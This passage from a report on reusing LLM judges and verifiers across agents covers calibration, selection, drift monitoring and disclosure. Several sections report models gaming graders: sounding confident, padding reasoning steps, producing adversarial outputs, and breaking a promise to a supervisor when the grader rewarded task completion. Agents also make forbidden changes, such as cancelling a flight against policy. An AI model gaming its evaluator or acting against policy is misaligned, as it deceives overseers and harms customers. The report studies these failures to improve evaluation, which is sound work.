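| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Claude's attempts | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Both | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Its own attempts | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Claude's attempts | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
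| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Both | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

For each agent, switching to a verifier trained on Claude's attempts reduced the number of issues solved by two out of 500, or 0.4 percentage points. The calibration error more than doubled for Max but fell for Flash. A team could therefore have used the Claude-trained verifier to pick Max's best attempt, but not to report the chance that it was correct.

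Using an older verifier to choose among an agent's attempts can give worse results than making a single attempt. When Shum and colleagues used the older SWE-Gym verifier to choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the chosen attempts solved 65.4% of issues, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt. Trajectory length may be the main reason. Shum and colleagues found that only 12.5% of trajectories fit within the verifier's 32,000-token limit.

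Nobody would have suspected a problem from the verifier's AUC on Max, which was 0.752. Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over attempts at all 500 issues together, so a verifier can score well by recognising easy issues, but choosing the best attempt requires telling successes from failures on the *same* issue.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, measured AUC within each task. Their predictor reads an agent's actions and their results, and compares each attempt with a few labelled attempts at the same task. They tested it on customer-service, function-calling and medical tasks, using agents built on DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini. On new tasks, a predictor trained on one agent had an average AUC of about 0.86 for that agent and 0.795 for the other two. Training on two agents raised the AUC for the third to 0.835, so more varied training data recovered much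 of the loss, though there was also more of it. The main results use four labelled successes and four labelled failures for every new task, so the method saves labels only when an agent attempts the same task many times.

A verifier may also help other agents without scoring their results. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained a critic on attempts by two coding models and had it guide agents while they worked. The critic raised the success rate of all six agents tested by 5.6 to 16.0 points. This is good evidence that its advice carries over, but doesn't show whether the critic could judge the agents' finished work equally well.

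### Good selection does not guarantee good training

A verifier that selects well can still fail as a training signal. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved best-of-32 selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Reinforcement learning with one steadily improved the agent, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. Selection uses only the highest score, while training uses the scores of every attempt. The verifier that failed in training had an AUC 0.095 lower and three times the calibration error. Its training data came only from Claude's attempts, but also had a narrower source of tasks and a higher share of failures, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

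An agent can also learn during training to exploit the shortcuts a verifier relies on. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), giving a verifier only the final patch reduced best-of-26 performance from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one failed attempt that it wrongly accepted, the verifier had attended most to passages where the agent said its fix worked. Jiapeng Li's prompted judges were hardly affected by such messages, but a trained verifier can learn that confident messages usually accompany correct patches. An agent trained against it could then earn more reward by sounding confident. In *R2E-Gym*, adding test results to the verifier's scores raised performance to 51%.

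Evaluators that score each step of a solution have the same weakness. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models in training split simple operations into many small steps to raise the share marked correct, and appended unrelated problems they had already solved. The paper compares these evaluators with other methods using a single base model, so it doesn't measure how well step scores carry over to another model's work.

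### Agents that learn about their grader

These shortcuts don't require an agent to represent the evaluator. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training also makes a model more responsive to what it believes the evaluator prefers. They took four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents in which the grader preferred one thing and users or the company's leadership preferred the opposite. Other copies were fine-tuned on documents with the preferences swapped. If a model's behaviour shifts with the grader's preference when the two are swapped, the model is following the grader.

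Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on code style, while their response to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. In one task, a model could succeed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The latest checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the earliest checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

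This suggests that an evaluator's error rates could depend on what the agent has learned about being graded. Labels collected early in training may not cover failures that appear only once the agent targets the grader, and publishing a new rubric could change the agent's behaviour as well as its scores. But Højmark and colleagues did not measure any judge's TPR or FPR, so the results don't show that a reused judge would accept more failures. Following the grader is harmless where the grader rewards the right thing. The evidence for a trend comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain on two of the four main evaluations.

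### An evaluator kept out of training

The main safeguard is to score the trained agent with a second evaluator that had no part in training it or choosing its outputs. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer open-ended questions and predict the scores GPT-5.4 would give its answers. GPT-5.4's scores supplied the reward. Two other judges then scored the answers. The table shows average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after training.

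| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 (used in training) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.644 → 0.704 | 0.575 → 0.599 | 0.682 → 0.718 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.788 → 0.792 | 0.637 → 0.660 | 0.828 → 0.843 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.568 → 0.575 | 0.464 → 0.483 | 0.631 → 0.658 |
| WildBench 2 | 0.560 → 0.567 | 0.465 → 0.488 | 0.633 → 0.649 |

Both outside judges scored the model higher after training and placed a model trained with a rival method between the two versions. On HelpSteer2 the gain was smaller under the outside judges, as one would expect if part of it were specific to GPT-5.4, but on the other three benchmarks it was larger. The absolute scores depended on the judge. On WildBench, the trained model scored 0.488 with one outside judge and 0.649 with the other, a gap many times larger than the improvement from training. A team could use these results to rank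 the models, but not to decide whether one meets a fixed quality standard. Zhang and colleagues note that every evaluator was a language model and that they trained each model only once.

Agreement between judges is weak reassurance if they share errors. Suppose the retailer sends agent A's 41 accepted attempts, 27 correct and 14 wrong, to a second judge that also has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. If the judges' errors are unrelated, the second judge accepts about 24 of the correct attempts and 3 of the wrong ones, so 90% of the attempts that pass both judges are correct. If their errors on wrong attempts have a correlation of 0.6, the second judge accepts about 10 of the wrong attempts, and only 72% of those that pass both are correct. Yet the judges would agree on 82% of the 41 attempts, compared with 66% if their errors were unrelated.

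A model trained against one judge can learn to produce flawed outputs that a second judge also scores highly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The models scored well with a separate "gold-standard" judge by producing adversarial outputs, which also earned high scores on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that uses a model as judge. A team that checked only these outside scores would have concluded that training had worked.

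The second evaluator also stops being independent once the team uses it to choose which version to keep. If a team scored 20 equally good checkpoints on 250 tasks each, with a judged success rate of around 60% and independent chance errors, the best one would appear about 6 points better than average. Using the same tasks for every checkpoint reduces this effect, but the team should still score the chosen version on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

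Reference labels on the new agent's output are a stronger check. The team can estimate how often delivered work is correct by labelling a random sample of only accepted attempts, but this isn't enough to estimate the FPR. In the selection example, about 130 labelled attempts per agent would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 66% and 49%.

Human labels can have the same problem. Jiapeng Li cites a 2025 finding by Wen and colleagues that training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to accept its mistakes. People who label a trained agent's work therefore need evidence beyond the agent's own account, such as the state of the order database.

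## Which decisions a shared evaluator can support, and when to check it again

Whether a team can reuse a judge on a new agent depends on how the team will use the scores. It may want to detect a broken agent, rank agents that perform very differently, report a success rate, apply a pass mark or choose between two similar agents. A judge that can't reliably rank two similar agents may still reliably detect one that has stopped working.

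### What each use demands

Many teams test versions of a customer-service agent by having one language model play the customer and another judge the conversations, then release the version that scores higher. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested this procedure on 25 agent configurations built on models from six providers. The tasks came from τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench), which determines success mainly by checking the final state of the database. Four judges scored about 3,700 conversations from 1 to 7 after reading the customer's goal and every tool call.

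The judge easily spotted broken agents in a separate test, in which Bodhwani and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations and deliberately crippled four, for example by ending every conversation after six steps. The eight working configurations succeeded on 62% to 68% of attempts and received average judge scores of 4.1 to 4.5. The crippled ones succeeded on 0% to 20% and averaged 1.7 to 2.7, so any alarm threshold between 2.7 and 4.1 would have separated the two groups. A free check of whether the conversation had run to its end tracked success slightly better than the judge's scores did. But among the 25 ordinary configurations, only 3.5% of 1,485 failures were conversations that stopped early, so this check would miss almost all of those failures.

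The judges also ranked agents well when the agents' success rates were far apart. Success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, and the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put the 25 configurations in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The other three judges had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 points, Opus 4.8 ranked the worse one higher only 0.9% of the time.

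Large gaps are safer because a ranking reverses only if the judged gap shifts by more than J times the true gap. With a J of 0.70, a 30-point lead holds under any shift below 21 points. With a J of 0.30, that limit drops to 9 points. A false-positive rate 20 points higher on an agent that fails half its tasks shifts the gap by 10 points, so a weak judge can rank two agents in the wrong order even when the true gap is wide.

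An evaluator can rank agents well and still get their success rates wrong. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran two GPT-4.1 agents through 2,160 τ²-bench conversations and had GPT-4.1 mini judge them. The judge accepted 96% of the conversations, while the benchmark's check passed 53%. To report an agent's success rate, a team needs to know how often the judge is wrong on that agent.

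A pass mark depends on the error rates in the same way. Suppose the retailer wants only agents that succeed at least 60% of the time. An agent that succeeds exactly 60% of the time would get a judged success rate of 62% if the judge had the same error rates as on A, so the retailer sets the pass mark at 62%. If the judge's false-positive rate on B is 35% instead of 20%, B will pass with a true success rate of only 49%.

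The average scores Bodhwani and colleagues list for each agent show the same problem. GPT-5.4 scored 5.51 in one configuration and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.00, although GPT-5.4 succeeded on 74% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 on 87%. With a pass mark of 5.2, GPT-5.4 would have passed and Opus 4.6, the better agent, would have failed.

A judge may also favor agents from its own model family. Opus 4.8 scored every kind of agent higher than GPT-5.5 did, but the difference was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the rest. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to self-preference, though comparing two judges can't show which one is biased. Opus 4.8 still ranked three OpenAI configurations first. The effect matters more for a pass mark than for a broad ranking, because the average scores of the 11 most successful agents span only 0.94 points.

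### Choosing within a close pair

Most release decisions involve agents of similar quality, and the judges did much worse on such pairs. Among the 87 pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 points, Opus 4.8 preferred the agent with the lower rate in 27, or 31%. The 95% interval is wide, from 11.6% to 50%, because many of the configurations are the same model at two temperature settings. When the rates differed by less than 5 points, it preferred the agent with the lower rate in 45% of pairs, which is close to chance. Pairs within 10 points made up 30% of all pairs, but 55% of pairs in the top half of the ranking.

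In some of these disagreements, the judge may have picked the better agent. The judge and the database check scored the same conversations, so a perfect judge would have agreed with the check on every pair. But each strong agent's measured success rate has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so when two agents are 3 points apart, the one with the lower measured rate may be better.

Bodhwani and colleagues tried several remedies. Averaging all four judges again gave 27 errors in 87 pairs. They also reweighted the simulated customers' personalities to bring the judge closer to human raters. This raised the rank correlation from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for the adjustment, but it fell to 0.68 on personalities they had left out.

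The only thing that helped was declining to rank two agents when the judge's scores for them differed by less than the scores' sampling noise. The error rate on the remaining pairs fell to 14.8%, but only 31% to 49% of the close pairs remained, depending on how strict the rule was. At the strict end, 27 pairs remained, so 14.8% would be four errors, too few to give a precise rate. A team can use this rule to avoid some unsupported choices, but it will often get no answer, and some of the answers it does get will still be wrong.

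Better labels may not be enough to rank two agents with close scores. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) compared the top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified using test results rather than a judge. Huang gave each of the 12 software projects equal weight and named a winner only if the lead was at least 2 points and its 95% interval excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs, 39 had no winner. After Huang adjusted for making 45 comparisons at once, none of the leads had an interval that excluded zero.

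The judges that overstated upgrades in Jiapeng Li's coding study still ranked agents quite well overall. Li reports rank agreement with the tests of 0.71 to 0.79 on Kendall's tau, so each judge put roughly 85% to 90% of all agent pairs in the right order. But that overall figure gives a developer no evidence about the one pair that matters for a release.

If two agents' success rates are still too close to tell apart, the team can choose between them on another criterion, such as cost. In one τ²-bench comparison, Huang calculated that the best choice switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the cheaper o4-mini once saving a dollar per conversation was worth about 5 points of success rate.

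### Agreement with people on the wrong question

Teams often validate a judge by checking that it agrees with human raters. This helps only if the raters judge what the team cares about. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate how satisfied a customer would be with each of 150 conversations, without telling them whether the agent had succeeded. The raters agreed well with one another. Two language models also scored satisfaction, and their scores correlated closely with the raters' (0.83 and 0.85), which validates both models by the usual standard.

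Satisfaction ratings were almost unrelated to task success. The raters considered 40 conversations satisfactory, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5%), close to the 57.3% failure rate across all 150 conversations. With only 40 satisfactory conversations, their failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 71%, so a modest relationship is possible. Ratings of clarity, politeness and helpfulness were no better guides. The configuration that stopped after six steps never completed a task, but its conversations were pleasant until they stopped, and its average satisfaction rating was 4.6, compared with 4.2 for a normal configuration that succeeded 67% of the time.

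The judge that considered the customer's goal and the tool calls did help distinguish successes from failures. In the main comparison, 20% of the conversations it accepted were failures, compared with 40% of all conversations. A team that wants to measure task success should therefore validate its judge against task success and treat satisfaction as a separate quality.

A judge's consistency is even weaker evidence. Im's judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when run twice, but agreed with the benchmark's check on only 56.2%. It accepted 98.5% of the conversations that passed the check and 92.3% of those that failed it, so its J was 0.06.

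The most serious mistakes were changes the agent should never have made. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a flight at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge accepted it. Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand and found 11 such forbidden changes. GPT-4.1 mini accepted all 11, even with the airline's policy in its prompt.

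A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted six of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy. With the policy it rejected all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the two labellers had considered correct in every respect. A simple rule that checked whether the agent had changed the database when the task called for it, and left it alone otherwise, caught all 11 forbidden changes and rejected only two of the 55 correct conversations. The rule can't detect a change with the wrong content, and a company would have to specify in advance which kinds of request should lead to a change.

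### Conditions for sharing an evaluator

A team can safely use a judge calibrated on one agent to grade another, without fully labelling the second agent's work, if five conditions hold. The team can check each condition.

The judge must apply the team's definition of success to both agents. To check this, two people should label the same sample of the new agent's work against a written standard, then read every case where the judge's label differs from theirs. If the labellers can't agree with each other, the team has no standard to test the judge against. Im's two labellers read the same policy and met to align their criteria, but they agreed on whether the agent had complied with it in only 74% of conversations. None of the four evaluators in Im's main comparison did better on compliance than a rule that labelled every conversation compliant.

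J must be high on every agent, because a good average can hide an agent on which the judge is useless. Checking this requires a random labelled sample from each agent, with the TPR and FPR reported separately. How high J must be depends on the purpose. If J is 0.30, a true 10-point lead appears as 3 points in the judge's scores, which may be acceptable for screening but not for reporting the size of the gap. With 20 labelled successes and 20 labelled failures, an estimated J of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.2. That is precise enough to rule out a useless judge, but not to show that J is the same on both agents.

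Any difference between the evaluator's error rates on the two agents must be small compared with the margin that matters for the decision. To test this, the team calculates how far the difference would shift the new agent's judged rate and checks whether the whole confidence interval for that shift fits inside the margin. This takes hundreds of labels when the margin is a few points.

Huang's test of calibration on unseen agents looks like evidence that teams can relax this condition. Huang used two weak evaluators of web agents, a rule-based check and a GPT-4o mini judge, and fitted a model that converts their verdicts into chances of success. When fitted on three agents and tested on the fourth, this model improved the Brier score in all eight combinations of evaluator and agent, by an average of 0.037 for the rule-based check and 0.052 for the judge.

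But these improvements can still leave large errors in an agent's estimated success rate. Suppose 70% of the work that a judge accepts from old agents is correct, but only 60% of what it accepts from a new one. A plain acceptance counts as a probability of 100%, which gives a Brier score of 0.40 on the new agent's accepted work. Replacing 100% with 70% improves the score to 0.25, although 70% is still 10 points too high. So Huang's result doesn't remove the need to check the judge's error rates on a new agent. The same tasks also recurred across the four agents, so new kinds of task would need their own test.

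The new agent's work must also resemble work in the calibration sample, a condition that also applies to ANCHOR. A team can compare conversation lengths, tools, languages and types of request, then read a few dozen examples to look for habits that this comparison would miss. A clear difference is a reason to stop and label some of the new agent's work, but finding none proves little. The agents' tasks must also overlap. In the web-agent data, Llama 3.3 had no attempts on the VisualWebArena benchmark, so no calibration could fairly compare all four agents on it.

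Finally, nobody should have used the judge's verdicts to train the agent or to choose its prompt or outputs. The team can check this from a record of how the developer built and selected the agent. If the verdicts were used in any of these ways, the team needs labels for a random sample of outputs from the agent as it will run in practice.

Two of these conditions apply whenever a team relies on the judge's scores: a shared standard of success and no optimisation against the judge. The others depend on the use:

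| Use | J on each agent | Shift in the judged rate that the use can tolerate | Unfamiliar kinds of output | Labels from the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a broken agent | Clearly above 0 | Tens of points | Acceptable if people also read a sample | A few dozen |
| Ranking agents far apart | Moderate | Less than J × the true gap | Read and label a sample first | A few dozen per agent |
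| Reporting a success rate | High | Less than the error the team can accept | Recalibrate first | Hundreds |
| Applying a pass mark | High | Less than the distance from the judged rate to the mark | Recalibrate first | Dozens if the agent is far from the mark, hundreds if it is near |
| Choosing within a close pair | Affects only how many labels the judge saves | Any, because a paired audit removes the bias | Acceptable with a paired audit | Often hundreds, for both agents on the same tasks |

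The last row has the loosest conditions because that decision rests on the labels, and the judge only adds precision. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language-model applications in general. It recommends using judges mainly for screening and catching regressions, and relying on something else for final certification when the stakes are high.

### Three decisions for the retailer

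Suppose the retailer adds a sentence to agent A's prompt telling it to confirm every refund before issuing it. The model, tools and tasks stay the same, so the old error rates are a reasonable starting point, and the team can use the judge to check that nothing has broken. The team should still read some of the new conversations, because a small edit can introduce a new behavior. If that behavior appears in 10% of conversations, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one example. The retailer can also apply Im's rule about database changes to each new version and have people review only the conversations whose result has changed.

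If the retailer wants to claim that the new prompt is *better*, it needs a paired audit because the two prompts are a close pair. A small edit is less likely to change the judge's error rates, but any real improvement will also be smaller and harder to detect.

Replacing A's underlying model is riskier, because the agent's style, habits and failures can all change at once. The retailer can use the old judge to detect a collapse in the success rate, but should not report that success has risen from 60% to 68% just because the judged rate has. A random sample of 100 labelled conversations would give the new agent's success rate to within about 10 points. If the new agent fails 40% of the time, the same sample would measure J to within about 0.15, which is enough to expose a judge that no longer works on the new agent. If J is still high and the retailer plans to score the agent every week,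 it can extend the sample to several hundred and recalibrate.

Another company's agent brings more unknowns, because the vendor may have tuned it against a similar judge, may supply only its final messages, and may quote results from a different test procedure. Huang found that o4-mini's success rate on τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks ranged from 42% to 99% across four ways of running the benchmark. Four systems scored 18 to 20 points higher when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded than when single attempts were scored. The retailer should therefore run the vendor's agent and its own on the same tasks with the same settings, and require complete records of tool calls.

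If the vendor's agent uses a model from the same company as the judge, Bodhwani and colleagues advise setting any pass mark with a judge from a different company. This guards against one known bias, but the retailer still can't assume that the second judge has the same error rates on both agents. The retailer can use a judge to drop vendors whose agents are far behind, after labelling a few dozen attempts by each agent to check that the judge isn't penalising a harmless habit. It should choose among the remaining vendors with paired audits.

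### Checking the judge with a frozen labelled set

Even after a judge has passed these checks, its provider may change it. Y. Li proposes using a frozen set of labelled anchors to detect such changes. The monitor has to test for a change after every new score, and ordinary significance tests aren't valid when repeated like this. When Y. Li applied a standard test at the 5% level after each observation, it raised false alarms in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

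Y. Li's monitor keeps a running total of the evidence instead. It records the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and calculates the average gap at the start. The total begins at 1, and after each re-scored anchor the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (starting gap − new gap).

λ sets how strongly each observation counts, and the monitor computes it from earlier observations only. If the judge has become harsher, the new gaps tend to be lower, so the factors tend to exceed 1 and the total grows. A second total, with the sign reversed, detects leniency. If the judge has not changed, each factor averages 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance of a total ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. Five scoring criteria and two directions give ten totals, so an alarm level of 100 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10%, however long the monitoring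 lasts.

The anchor set has to be large enough, and the judge has to re-score it often. The newer Gemini judge in Y. Li's test raised scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 new items, the monitor detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five new items, it detected the change in all 60, typically after about 500 items. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the monitor detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger anchor set.

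Too few anchors can also lead a team to blame the product for a change in the judge. If the judge becomes harsher, the product's scores fall at once, and the product alarm may go off before the judge alarm. In a simulation where only the judge changed, by a large artificial shift, the product was wrongly blamed in 48 of 60 runs with the smaller anchor set. With the larger set, that error never occurred on the same dataset, but it did occur in five of 60 runs on the summaries.

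Teams should look at error rates on the anchors rather than individual changes of verdict. When Jiapeng Li had three judges re-grade 100 patches with the same prompt, each repeated its earlier verdict on only 86 to 91. Some changes are therefore normal and may come from randomness in the model's output as well as provider updates.

Steady anchor results can't show that the judge is accurate on a new agent, because the anchors contain none of that agent's work. *PromptOps* (2026) defines *judge drift* broadly enough to include cases where a fixed judge agrees less with people solely because the cases it grades have changed. Anchors can also go out of date. If the retailer changes its refund policy, the old labels are no longer correct, and staff have to relabel the anchors.

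### When to collect new labels

Detecting an evaluator's errors on current work requires labels from that work. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a routine for a judge that screens short texts explaining why a service recommends a title. Each week the team draws about 300 texts for human review, including ones the judge rejected, and takes more from newly added titles, where it expects problems first. At least three people rate the sample, and the team compares the judge's performance with the range among the raters. If the judge drifts, the team retunes it, reviews the new rubric by hand before using it, and keeps the old one as a fallback. The judge stayed within the human range in every weekly sample during a large trial, so the trial never tested the retuning step.

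A weekly sample suits a product that changes gradually. An agent can change completely overnight, so its developer shouldn't wait for the next scheduled check. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend rechecking after particular events instead of on fixed dates. Combining their list with the failures described in earlier sections gives these triggers:

| Event | Why the old error rates may no longer apply | What to do |
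|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or settings change | The judge may be stricter or more lenient on the same work | Re-score the frozen set and existing labelled work from each current agent |
| The agent's model, tools or instructions change | The agent may have new habits or less obvious failures | Label a random sample of its new work |
| The simulated customer changes | The agent will have different conversations | Label a sample of the new conversations |
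| The policy or definition of success changes | Old labels may be wrong | Relabel the frozen set and some work from every agent under comparison |
| New types of request appear | The calibration sample didn't include them | Label a sample of the new types |
| A developer trains or selects agents using the judge | Failures that the judge accepts become more common | Label the output that survives selection |
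| The leading candidates are close | Small differences in error can decide the winner | Run a paired audit |
| Judged scores move but the frozen set does not | The agent's quality or the judge's errors on its work may have changed | Label current work before crediting the agent |

It is easy to forget the simulated customer because it isn't part of the judge. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced a Claude model with GPT-5.4 in that role, the average success rate of the same agents on the same tasks fell from 32% to 21%. A team that changed the simulator and the agent together could blame the agent for a drop that the simulator caused.

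### What to disclose with a score

If a report gives only the judge's name and the agent's score, readers can't tell whether the judge is reliable on another agent. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which introduces software for stress-testing judges, notes that developers rarely measure the reliability of a judge's full configuration, including its model, rubric and prompt, or report that reliability alongside benchmark results.

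Jiapeng Li recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each version of an agent next to that version's score. Raw counts are best because they also show how precise the rates are. The report should state which agent's work the calibration labels came from, who or what produced them, when, and how the team chose the sample. The date matters because an agent or judge with the same name may have changed since then. The report also needs the judge's version and prompt, the pass threshold, any simulated customer, and the number of attempts per task. It should disclose whether anyone used the judge to train the agent or choose among its outputs. For a comparison, Huang would add the smallest lead the team considers meaningful and an interval for the measured lead.

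For agent B, the retailer could write: "The judge accepted 68% of 1,000 conversations. In November 2026, staff checked a random 345 of them against the order database without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had accepted 186 of the 207 successes and 48 of the 138 failures. The staff's labels put B's success rate at 60%, plus or minus 5 points." A reader can calculate from these counts that J is 0.55 and that the judge overstates B's success rate by about 8 points. If the only labels came from agent A, the retailer should say so, give their date, and call the 68% the judge's acceptance rate instead of B's success rate.
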